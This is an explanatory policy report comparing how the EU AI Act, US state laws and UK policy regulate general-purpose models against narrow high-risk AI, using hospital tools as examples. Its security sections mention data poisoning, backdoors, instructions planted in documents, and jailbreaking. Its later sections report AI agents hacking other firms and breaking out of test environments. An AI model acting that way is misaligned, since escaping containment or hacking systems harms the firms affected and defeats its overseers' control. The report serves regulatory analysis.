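# Should general-purpose AI models be regulated more tightly than narrow AI in high-risk uses?

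## What general-purpose and narrow AI are, and what tighter regulation could mean

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data, mostly text, and other people can adapt it to many tasks. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama are well-known families. Narrow AI does one job, such as estimating a patient's risk of a dangerous infection or a borrower's risk of default. Hospitals, banks, employers and public bodies put both kinds to high-risk uses, in which an error can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. Governments have to decide whether their strictest rules should apply to the few general-purpose models that many products are built on, or to each high-risk use, whatever technology the product contains.

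Narrow and general-purpose AI differ technically mostly in how they are trained. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes narrow systems, which it calls task-specific, as products of supervised learning. Developers gather past cases with known outcomes and fit a model that reproduces those outcomes, hoping it will also get new cases right. A general-purpose model starts with self-supervised training. Developers blank out words in ordinary text and train the model to fill them in, so the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. The model thereby forms an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained on. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also centres its definition of general-purpose models on "significant generality".

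The line between general-purpose and narrow AI is not clear. Wang and colleagues still count a model as general-purpose after someone has adapted it to make a single kind of prediction. Models built for one field can also be hard to classify. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, has announced a family of medical models called Curiosity. HIT Consultant reports that they learn from anonymised patient records to predict patients' journeys through care. These models cover one field and use one sort of data, but they could be used to answer many different questions. Any definition based on breadth has to specify how broad a model must be to count as general-purpose.

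### From the model maker to the ward

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, use the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, another adapts it for the app, and two unrelated hospitals supply the records for the adaptation. That makes four organisations, not counting the one that rents out the computers. The model maker trains the model, the application maker builds the product, and the deployer, here a hospital, uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) instead applies "deployer" to firms that customise a model. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, point out that OpenAI is a research lab, a supplier of models and the operator of its own chatbot.

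Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. The model maker usually keeps the weights and sells access through an online interface, which lets the application maker send text to a remote computer and get text back. That computer may belong to a third company. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a five-hospital trust in London that reached OpenAI's GPT-4 through a private connection to Microsoft's cloud. Whoever runs the interface can update the model, restrict it or switch it off. In June 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone.

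The alternative is to publish the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with its Kimi K3 model a few weeks later. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy or repair it remotely. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe a Brussels university hospital that runs a downloadable model, Qwen3-235B, on its own server. The server cost $400,000, but they estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model for under $50,000.

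Application makers then adapt the model. The lightest method is a prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the model with every request. They can also have the software fetch relevant documents and add them to the prompt. Fine-tuning goes further and continues the training on specialised examples, which changes the model's weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats fine-tuning as joint production, in which the model maker contributes the model and computing power, and the downstream firm contributes data and expertise. Wang and colleagues note, however, that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how its maker built it, and that the maker need not know what the fine-tuning is for.

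Integration, or building the model into a working product, can involve a good deal of design. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* examines a tool that summarises hospital stays. The tool first uses GPT-3.5 to condense each eligible note of more than 500 characters. GPT-4 then merges the results into daily summaries and identifies what changed from one day to the next, and the final summary draws on those changes. The application adds this sequence of steps to the models OpenAI supplied.

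Each party sees a different part of the product. The model maker knows and can change its training data, tests and safeguards, but it cannot foresee every clinical use. The application maker controls the prompt, fine-tuning, clinical testing and error monitoring but, according to Fast Company Middle East, cannot easily find weaknesses that came with the base model. Hopkins and colleagues add that a firm usually knows its direct suppliers but often knows little about *their* suppliers, and that an upstream update can break a product in ways the downstream firm cannot undo. The deployer decides who uses the tool, on which patients and with what checks. Its staff understand the use best but may never hear about failures that someone further up the chain has already found.

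### A notes summariser and a sepsis alarm

Two products from Epic show this in practice. The notes summariser is built on a general-purpose model. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested a version of it at UC San Diego Health in August and September 2024. A physician picked notes from a patient's record, and the software sent them to GPT-4 with a fixed prompt and returned a summary. OpenAI had released this model in March 2023, and the notes and summary together had to fit within 8,192 tokens, the small units of text that such models process. One physician complained that this left room for only two notes.

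The hospital could change little about the tool. Every site had the same prompt, although emergency doctors and family doctors look for different things in a chart, and Kahl and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the omissions physicians reported. The hospital's physicians still have to verify each summary and would be liable for acting on a wrong one. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports the August launch of Ergo Visit, which compiles and summarises patient information for outpatient appointments. Clinicians now use Epic's chart-summary feature more than 16 million times a month, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live*.

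The other product is a narrow AI alarm for sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. The first version, from 2018, is a penalised logistic regression, which gives each item in a patient's record a weight and adds up the weighted items to estimate the risk. The items include demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version at four US health systems, where it gave every emergency and admitted patient a score between 0 and 100 every fifteen minutes, and high scores triggered alerts to staff.

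Epic designed the alarm for one purpose and sells it for that purpose, so the chain behind it is short. Oddly, this narrow tool was also more adjustable than the summariser. All four health systems had the new version of the alarm fine-tuned on data from their own past patients before they switched it on, though its accuracy still varied between them. The summariser came with the same prompt for everyone.

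Many hospitals use the alarm. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Narrow tools from record vendors are also common. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for health technology, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024. It also found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their records.

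### Securing a model and securing an application

Calls for tighter rules often mean security rules, and the model and the application need protection against different threats. Securing a model means protecting its weights and the process that produced them. An intruder might steal the weights, tamper with them, or insert corrupted examples into the training data, an attack known as data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model maker and any cloud company that hosts a copy control most of the defences.

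Securing an application means controlling what goes into it, what it may read or do, and what it connects to. At the Brussels hospital, Griot and colleagues kept the model and the document search on the internal network, without needing an outside internet connection. They made local copies of the outside sources that posed a risk of leaks, and let the assistant reach an external document store only through a secured gateway that excludes patient data. Separate software manages access and caps usage. These measures would not reveal a backdoor in the downloaded weights. They would still be needed if the weights were flawless, because the application could otherwise let any employee query any patient's chart.

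How a model is supplied affects which security risks matter. Theft hardly matters for weights that the maker has already published, but tampering does, since a hospital could download an altered copy. Some attacks involve both the model and the application. For example, someone can plant text in a document that the model then treats as an instruction. The model is susceptible to the attack, but the damage depends largely on what the application allows the model to reach. The sepsis alarm could also have faults in either layer. Corrupted patient histories in the training data would be a fault in the model, while a broken feed of laboratory results would be a fault in the application.

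### Generality, stakes and number of dependants

The summariser and the alarm differ in generality, but they are much more alike in the stakes of their use and the number of organisations that depend on the same component. Arguments about regulation tend to treat these two properties as part of generality. A missed alarm can delay treatment for a patient with sepsis. A bad summary can mislead a doctor just as seriously. In one case from San Diego, a cardiology note described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe, but the summary described it as moderate. Both products come from a vendor with hundreds of hospital customers. Other products combine these properties differently.

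| Product | Model inside | Stakes | Dependants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's notes summariser | General-purpose | High | Many hospitals; GPT-4 itself also serves other industries |
| Epic's sepsis alarm, version 2 | Narrow | High | 731 hospitals |
| The Brussels assistant | General-purpose | High | One hospital; the Qwen model has other users |
| An app that writes children's stories | General-purpose | Usually low | Varies |
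| A scheduling tool that one hospital builds for itself | Narrow | Usually low | One hospital |

The last column shows why the number of dependants is hard to state. The Brussels assistant had 1,028 users in a single hospital, but the model beneath it is available to anyone, so any count needs to be clear about whether it covers the product or the model. The term "shared algorithm" means any algorithm, general or narrow, that many separate organisations depend on, so it includes both GPT-4 and the sepsis alarm.

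General-purpose models and narrow AI in high-risk uses differ in more than one way. A general-purpose model is a component with no fixed use, while a sepsis alarm is a finished product in a particular setting. Existing proposals tend to pick one property as the trigger for stricter rules. In model-based regulation the trigger is a feature of the model, such as the computing power used to train it, and in use-based regulation it is what the system does and to whom. Neither approach directly counts how many others depend on a system, although both may cover widely shared systems among the rest.

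### What "more tightly" can mean

Suppose the law requires someone to measure, before release, how often a clinical tool leaves out or gets wrong a fact that matters for treatment. Lawmakers could tighten that rule for general-purpose models in at least three ways.

The obvious way to regulate general-purpose AI more tightly is to add requirements. A general-purpose model used to write summaries on a hospital ward would have to pass a larger test or wait for official approval, while a narrow tool on the same ward would not. This would increase the total amount of required safety work.

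Lawmakers could instead move the same duty to a different party, so that OpenAI runs the test rather than Epic, or Epic rather than the hospital. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) discuss this choice in terms of the "least-cost avoider", the tort-law term for whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. Their example is an AI system that produces plausible medical misinformation. The developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the firm offering it could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein expect reasonable people to disagree about which of the four is the least-cost avoider.

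The remaining possibility is to change enforcement. The same parties would have the same duties, but the regulator would send its limited number of inspectors to the makers of general-purpose models first. Curl and Rozenshtein treat enforcement separately from responsibility. They ask whether anybody can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to check it, and whether the penalties deter. They also cite research on crime which finds that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. If the same is true of companies, inspecting a firm sooner could change its conduct without any new law.

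A person can accept one of these and reject another. Someone might want OpenAI to test for the flaws that only OpenAI can find, but still think the summariser and the alarm should carry the same total burden. A regulator might oppose every extra duty on general-purpose models but still inspect their makers first, or it might start with the sepsis vendor because 731 hospitals run its alarm. A legislature could also add duties for model makers while inspectors keep visiting hospitals. Heavier or reassigned duties appear in the text of a law, but enforcement priorities are harder to see and often show up only in an agency's budget and its choice of cases.

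## How current laws divide duties between model makers and application makers

The European Union's AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, but it was first drafted to regulate uses. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned a few practices, imposed most duties on systems for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and required little of other systems. It did not make clear how the rules applied to a company that trained a model with no particular use in mind.

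In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the draft AI Act that added duties for makers of "foundation models", another name for general-purpose models. Makers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, vet their training data, write documentation for firms building on the model, and register it. They would also have had to give every foundation model, whatever its size, an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

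France, Germany and Italy objected that November in a joint paper. They argued that the risks came from applications of AI rather than the technology itself, and that makers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. France and Germany also had an industrial interest, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were start-ups that hoped to compete with the American labs.

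Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023 by splitting general-purpose models into two tiers. Every maker would have to provide some documentation, and the makers of the most capable models would also have to test them, manage their risks and secure them. Parliament had wanted the security duty to cover all foundation models, but the agreement applied it only to the upper tier. The high-risk rules still depended on how a system was used. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

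### What the Act requires of each party

The Act uses "provider" for both a model maker, which provides a model, and an application maker, which provides a system. The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* requires every maker of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give application makers enough information to understand the model and meet their own duties, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content. None of these duties concerns security. A maker that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights public, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

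The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models that can spread through the products built on them. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. One criterion is reach, and the annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

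*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives makers in the upper tier four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, these duties apply whether the maker supplies the model on its own or inside a product.

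The security rule for high-risk systems is longer. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The system must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its provider must take measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The same rule applies to narrow and general-purpose AI. If Epic sold its sepsis alarm in Europe as a high-risk system, it would have to meet Article 15 for the statistical model and the application together, because it makes both.

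The two security rules also protect against different things. The Act's recitals connect the Article 55 duty with leaks, theft, unauthorised access and people getting around a model's safeguards. Article 55 doesn't mention accuracy or robustness. Article 15 covers systems that fail the people they are used on. A model maker could guard its weights perfectly and still supply a model that follows an instruction hidden in a patient's file. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both provisions.

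Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. A hospital that turned an ordinary chatbot into a triage tool for emergency patients could therefore take on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original supplier would then have to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. The supplier can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

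Fine-tuning rarely turns an application maker into a model maker under EU law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest testing whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training, a threshold few application makers will approach.

### Who secures a summariser built on a smaller model?

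Suppose a company sells European hospitals a tool that summarises patients' notes to inform their treatment. It builds the tool on Qwen3-235B, the downloadable model that the Brussels hospital uses. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, reports that it trained the model on about 36 trillion tokens and that 22 billion of the model's parameters are active for any one token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

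6 × (22 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24

That is about half the threshold. Unless the Commission designates the model, it has no systemic risk in law.

The summariser itself may well count as high-risk. EU medical device law generally requires an outside body to approve software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and this requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. A tool that only retrieves notes might not be high-risk, so the classification depends heavily on the purpose its maker declares.

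In this example, Alibaba has no security duty under Article 53 or 55. It must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training content, and its open-source licence exempts it from the rest. The application maker must meet all the requirements of Article 15. It has to deal with instructions hidden in patients' notes and take appropriate measures against a backdoor in weights it did not train.

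So the Act does make someone responsible for each weakness in the product, and the gap is narrower than it first appears from Articles 15 and 55. But the responsible company often can't fix the weakness at its source. The application maker has the security duty but can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and Alibaba, which can do both, has no such duty.

How much this matters depends on what an application maker can do from outside the model. When the Act was still a draft, the Joint Research Centre (2023), the Commission's science service, concluded that a system could meet the cybersecurity requirement through measures outside the model, as long as they effectively reduced the risk. For the summariser, these might include limiting which records it can open or checking each summary against the original notes. The centre also warned that some high-risk systems using emerging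 techniques might be unable to comply. Their makers would have to pick a different model or keep the product off the market.

Article 25's chain rules offer some help by requiring the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the maker needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added AI models by name to the things such suppliers provide and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are generally exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. In principle, then, our application maker needs a written agreement with Alibaba, which may not know that the application maker has downloaded its model. The agreement would cover only information and assistance, so it would not oblige Alibaba to secure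 the model to any particular standard.

Switching to a model above the threshold would trigger Article 55, which gives the model's maker its own security duty. That duty would help protect the weights from tampering. It would do less about ordinary unreliability on the ward, which remains the application maker's responsibility under Article 15.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for products with digital elements, doesn't fill the gap either. It excludes products covered by the medical device regulation, including this summariser. Medical device law has its own IT security rules, but they too bind the device's maker. The Act will cover many other high-risk tools, such as installed software that screens job applicants, when its main duties start in December 2027. Those duties fall chiefly on the manufacturer of the finished product, who must take care that other firms'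 components do not compromise it. A model sold as downloadable software might itself count as a product, but a model that customers reach only through an online interface fits the definition less well. Open-source software that nobody sells is largely exempt.

Under the European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, a high-risk system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. This spares application makers some duplicate work but does not add to model makers' duties.

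### Model makers face enforcement first

The July 2026 amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk uses. The National Law Review explains that duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The European Union said that technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would apply the rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

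| Rule | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55 | Makers of new general-purpose models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Articles 53 and 55 | Makers of models already on the market before August 2025 | August 2027 |
| Articles 15 and 25, listed uses such as hiring and credit | Mainly application makers | December 2027 |
| Articles 15 and 25, products such as medical devices | Mainly application makers | August 2028 |

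The duty to sign written agreements is in Article 25, which is in the postponed part of the Act. Until it takes effect, application makers have to rely on the information Article 53 already entitles them to and on whatever they can negotiate.

Older products get further relief. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A summariser launched in early 2028 could stay outside Article 15 for years, although replacing the model inside it might count as a significant change. Medical device and data protection law would still apply to it throughout.

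For now, only the EU's model-based rules have an enforcer. The order of enforcement reflects which standards and authorities were ready, so it is weak evidence that lawmakers consider models the greater danger. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and many of the systems that model makers build on their own models. National authorities supervise most systems that other firms build, as well as medical devices regardless of who makes them.

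The AI Office's powers over models began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit is small for the job, with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to makers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then it also had incidents to look into, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a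 Commission spokesman who told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. That was true of the powers over models, but most of the rules for high-risk uses would not apply for more than a year.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first enforcement test of the EU's AI Act. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, describes it as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release, so if an incident involved such a model, the companies could argue that their duties had not yet begun.

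### American states regulate both, in separate laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and most of its binding AI rules come from the states. California was the first to act on models. Its governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later bills dropped provisions such as developer liability and focused on transparency. One of these, the less strict SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

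Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The framework must explain how the company secures the weights of unreleased models. California leaves the level of security largely to the developer, but a company that falls short of its own published framework can face a penalty. The law is aimed at catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, rather than at errors like a summariser missing a drug allergy.

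New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

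The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, which companies made by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord applies to named companies rather than to particular uses, so an application maker that buys a model from one of the six makes no commitments under it.

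In 2024 Colorado passed the best-known American law that regulates AI by its use. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, whatever kind of model was involved. The law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to give documentation to the organisations using their systems. Those organisations had to assess the system's impact, notify the people affected and offer a way to appeal. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, which gave its next session time to revise the law. The 2024 text still shows how a use-based law can divide duties, but Colorado's current requirements may differ.

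Other states have been wary of laws that broad. Texas lawmakers replaced a similar bill, HB 1709, with a much narrower one. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found that states generally moved in 2025 from sweeping frameworks to narrower rules centred on transparency. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 state AI bills that year, of which almost 150 became law.

Most state AI bills appear to regulate how AI is used. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey from the International Center for Law & Economics, found that roughly three-quarters of the state bills it examined focus on downstream uses rather than on how developers design or train models. The survey, a contribution to the debate over whether Congress should override state AI laws, suggests that Congress could take over the rules for models and leave most state legislation in place.

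The three-quarters figure is good evidence of where state legislators direct their attention, but much weaker evidence of which companies carry the larger burden. Truth on the Market points out that a bill nominally about use can regulate models in practice. For example, if a fraud law makes model developers liable for what their customers do, developers will have to change how they build their models. A count of bills also gives a minor disclosure rule the same weight as SB 53.

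### The British sector-by-sector approach

The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including one on safety, security and robustness, and asked regulators to apply them in their own sectors. The medicines regulator decides whether a clinical tool is a medical device, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises a bank's use of a credit model, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law in both cases. A hospital summariser is subject to health care rules whatever model it contains. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, a product that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to be a medical device, while one that only transcribes may not be.

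Some British rules apply directly to suppliers, notably in finance, where regulators can oversee suppliers that the government designates as critical. Otherwise, makers of general-purpose models deal with the government mostly voluntarily. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models with the companies' cooperation. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

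In January 2025, the government published a voluntary code of practice on AI security that addresses both the developers of AI and the organisations that run it. The code has no compute threshold, so its recommendations also cover the makers of models like Qwen3-235B, which fall below the EU's threshold.

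## The case for stricter rules on widely shared models

Britain's code of practice recommends that developers secure their models but does not require them to. In the autumn of 2026, two parliamentary committees called for binding law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have less power and are worse placed to prevent harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in British rules for the most capable models and proposed, among other measures, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

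Campaigners and academics have made similar demands in Brussels, Ottawa and Washington. They rely on four arguments, which do not all support rules for the same models.

### One flaw can reach every product

Under the draft AI Act of early 2023, the high-risk rules might have applied to a general-purpose system only once someone used it for a high-risk purpose. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that this was too late, because by then the maker has already chosen the training data, and any bias or privacy violation in it will "trickle down into a myriad of possible future applications". They wanted the law to give makers a reason to think about safety from the start.

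The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, made a similar argument in reply to the French, German and Italian paper of November 2023. The institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* calls a foundation model a "single failure point". It argues that a more accurate and robust model would make every application built on it more reliable, while biased training data will produce more discriminatory outputs whatever the application makers do.

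If that is right, testing a model once can achieve as much as testing many products separately. Suppose that 50 companies build on a model with a hidden flaw. Each company's test has a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw, and the model maker's more thorough test has an eight-in-ten chance. On average, five products end up without the flaw if each company tests and repairs only its own product, compared with 40 if the model maker tests and repairs the model.

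If the model maker's test misses the flaw, all 50 companies are left with it. The 50 separate tests have an advantage here because, if they are independent, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. But the discovery helps the other 49 companies only if the finder reports it and the model maker acts.

This argument assumes that a model's flaws survive fine-tuning and the application's own safeguards, which is an empirical question. Concern about single points of failure is also a reason for strict rules on widely shared narrow algorithms, since a flaw in Epic's sepsis alarm could reach hundreds of hospitals.

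### Only the model maker can see the data and change the model

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, led a group of experts who opposed any exemption for general-purpose AI. The institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* introduces their brief, which more than 50 others signed. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) reports the brief's argument that application makers cannot effectively reduce the risks they inherit from a model, since they may know little about its training data or architecture. Sarah Myers West, one of the brief's leaders, told Hendrix that regulating only application makers might give everyone involved a kind of plausible deniability.

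Another of the leaders, Mehtab Khan, gave the example of a model that lets anyone imitate a musician's style without paying the musician. A regulator checking for copyright infringement would have to look at how the company collected its data and what licences it held, because little of this would be visible in the finished music app.

The brief also objected to disclaimers, because a model maker could state that its model was not for medical use, sell it to companies that serve hospitals, and leave those companies with the responsibility. Helberger and Diakopoulos found the same loophole in the draft Act, which let a maker avoid the high-risk rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. They thought this left makers with almost no incentive to deal with such risks. OpenAI was already setting its own conditions for uses such as health care and finance. Helberger and Diakopoulos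 wanted regulators to check whether such contract terms were fair.

The final Act closed part of the loophole. A supplier can still avoid the Article 25 duty to help application makers by ruling out high-risk uses, but a model maker cannot use a disclaimer to avoid its duties under Articles 53 and 55.

Application makers can reduce some of the risks they inherit from a model. The Joint Research Centre concluded that effective measures outside a model can be enough for cybersecurity, and a company that downloads Qwen3-235B can retrain it, though it can't see what data Alibaba trained it on. The argument that application makers can't reduce inherited risks is therefore strongest for faults in the training data, and for models that customers can use only through an online interface.

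The case for stricter rules also depends on the model and the product coming from different companies. Epic's hospital customers cannot see all the data behind its sepsis alarm either, but Epic makes both the model and the finished product, so a rule for products already applies to the company that can fix the alarm.

### A few companies are easier to supervise than thousands

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 essay addressed to Britain's Labour government, Ritchie argues that regulating model makers is more efficient than regulating intermediaries. His example is a rule that models must resist jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A regulator could ask the leading model makers to meet this rule once, instead of asking intermediaries thousands of times when they lack the expertise and means to do so. He compares this with road safety,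 where the law regulates how people drive but also requires carmakers to fit seat belts.

The AI Office's small evaluation unit could plausibly monitor the few leading model makers, but not every company that builds on their models. The Future of Life Institute says that regulating only applications would burden small firms, a concern it says the European Digital SME Alliance raised on behalf of 45,000 enterprises.

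The business committee warns that because the British AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, there is no guarantee that it can examine models before release or that anything will be done when it and a company disagree about safety. Ritchie calls the institute a fire alarm without sprinklers. He also expects cooperation to weaken as models become more dangerous, because a company that learns of a new risk from the institute could face negligence claims if it fails to act.

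Most of these few companies are American or Chinese, which is a problem for Britain. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test the most advanced models before release. He feared that Britain could lose access to them. Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created.

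Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Those figures do not measure how a British model law would affect releases, since Britain had no such law when companies held those models back.

Ritchie replies that a regulator need not block models automatically, and that the power to refuse one would give Britain more leverage in negotiations. He would keep the AI Security Institute separate from the regulator and strictly limit what the two could share, to protect the institute's access. He accepts that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would not keep out a virus that someone abroad had made with it.

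### Some dangers belong to no particular use

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told Canadian MPs that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, which people might use in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he compared regulating such a system one use at a time to a losing game of whac-a-mole. He said the more extreme risks come from the model itself, so the law has to regulate the model.

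The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, names three such problems: misuse across many fields, unusually fast progress, and systems that escape human control. It thinks regulating by use made sense when developers built nearly every AI system for a narrow purpose. It now wants a central regulator to set stricter requirements for more capable models.

The Future of Life Institute argued that limits on how companies develop and distribute a technology can reduce harm even when it falls into the wrong hands. It also argued that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading pathogens, and that no other product can deceive its users autonomously. The institute was responding to the comparison of AI to a hammer, which is one version of the opposing view that AI is a tool, so its effects depend on how people use it. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*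 (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) later took that view.

Much of this was speculative in 2023, but the evidence is now better. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools broke the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. The business committee says that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A law that applies only to listed uses would not cover an escape during testing, because no hospital or bank has yet put the agent to use.

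This argument, though, supports rules for the most *capable* models, which may not be the most widely shared. The hospital-course summariser described earlier uses GPT-3.5 for part of its work. Many products could depend on a model that old even if it were little help to a hacker, while a company's newest unreleased model might be very dangerous and have no outside users. Regulators would start with the old model if their main concern were shared flaws rather than dangerous abilities, which would be a reason to start with the new one.

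### Innovation, systemic risk and clear rules

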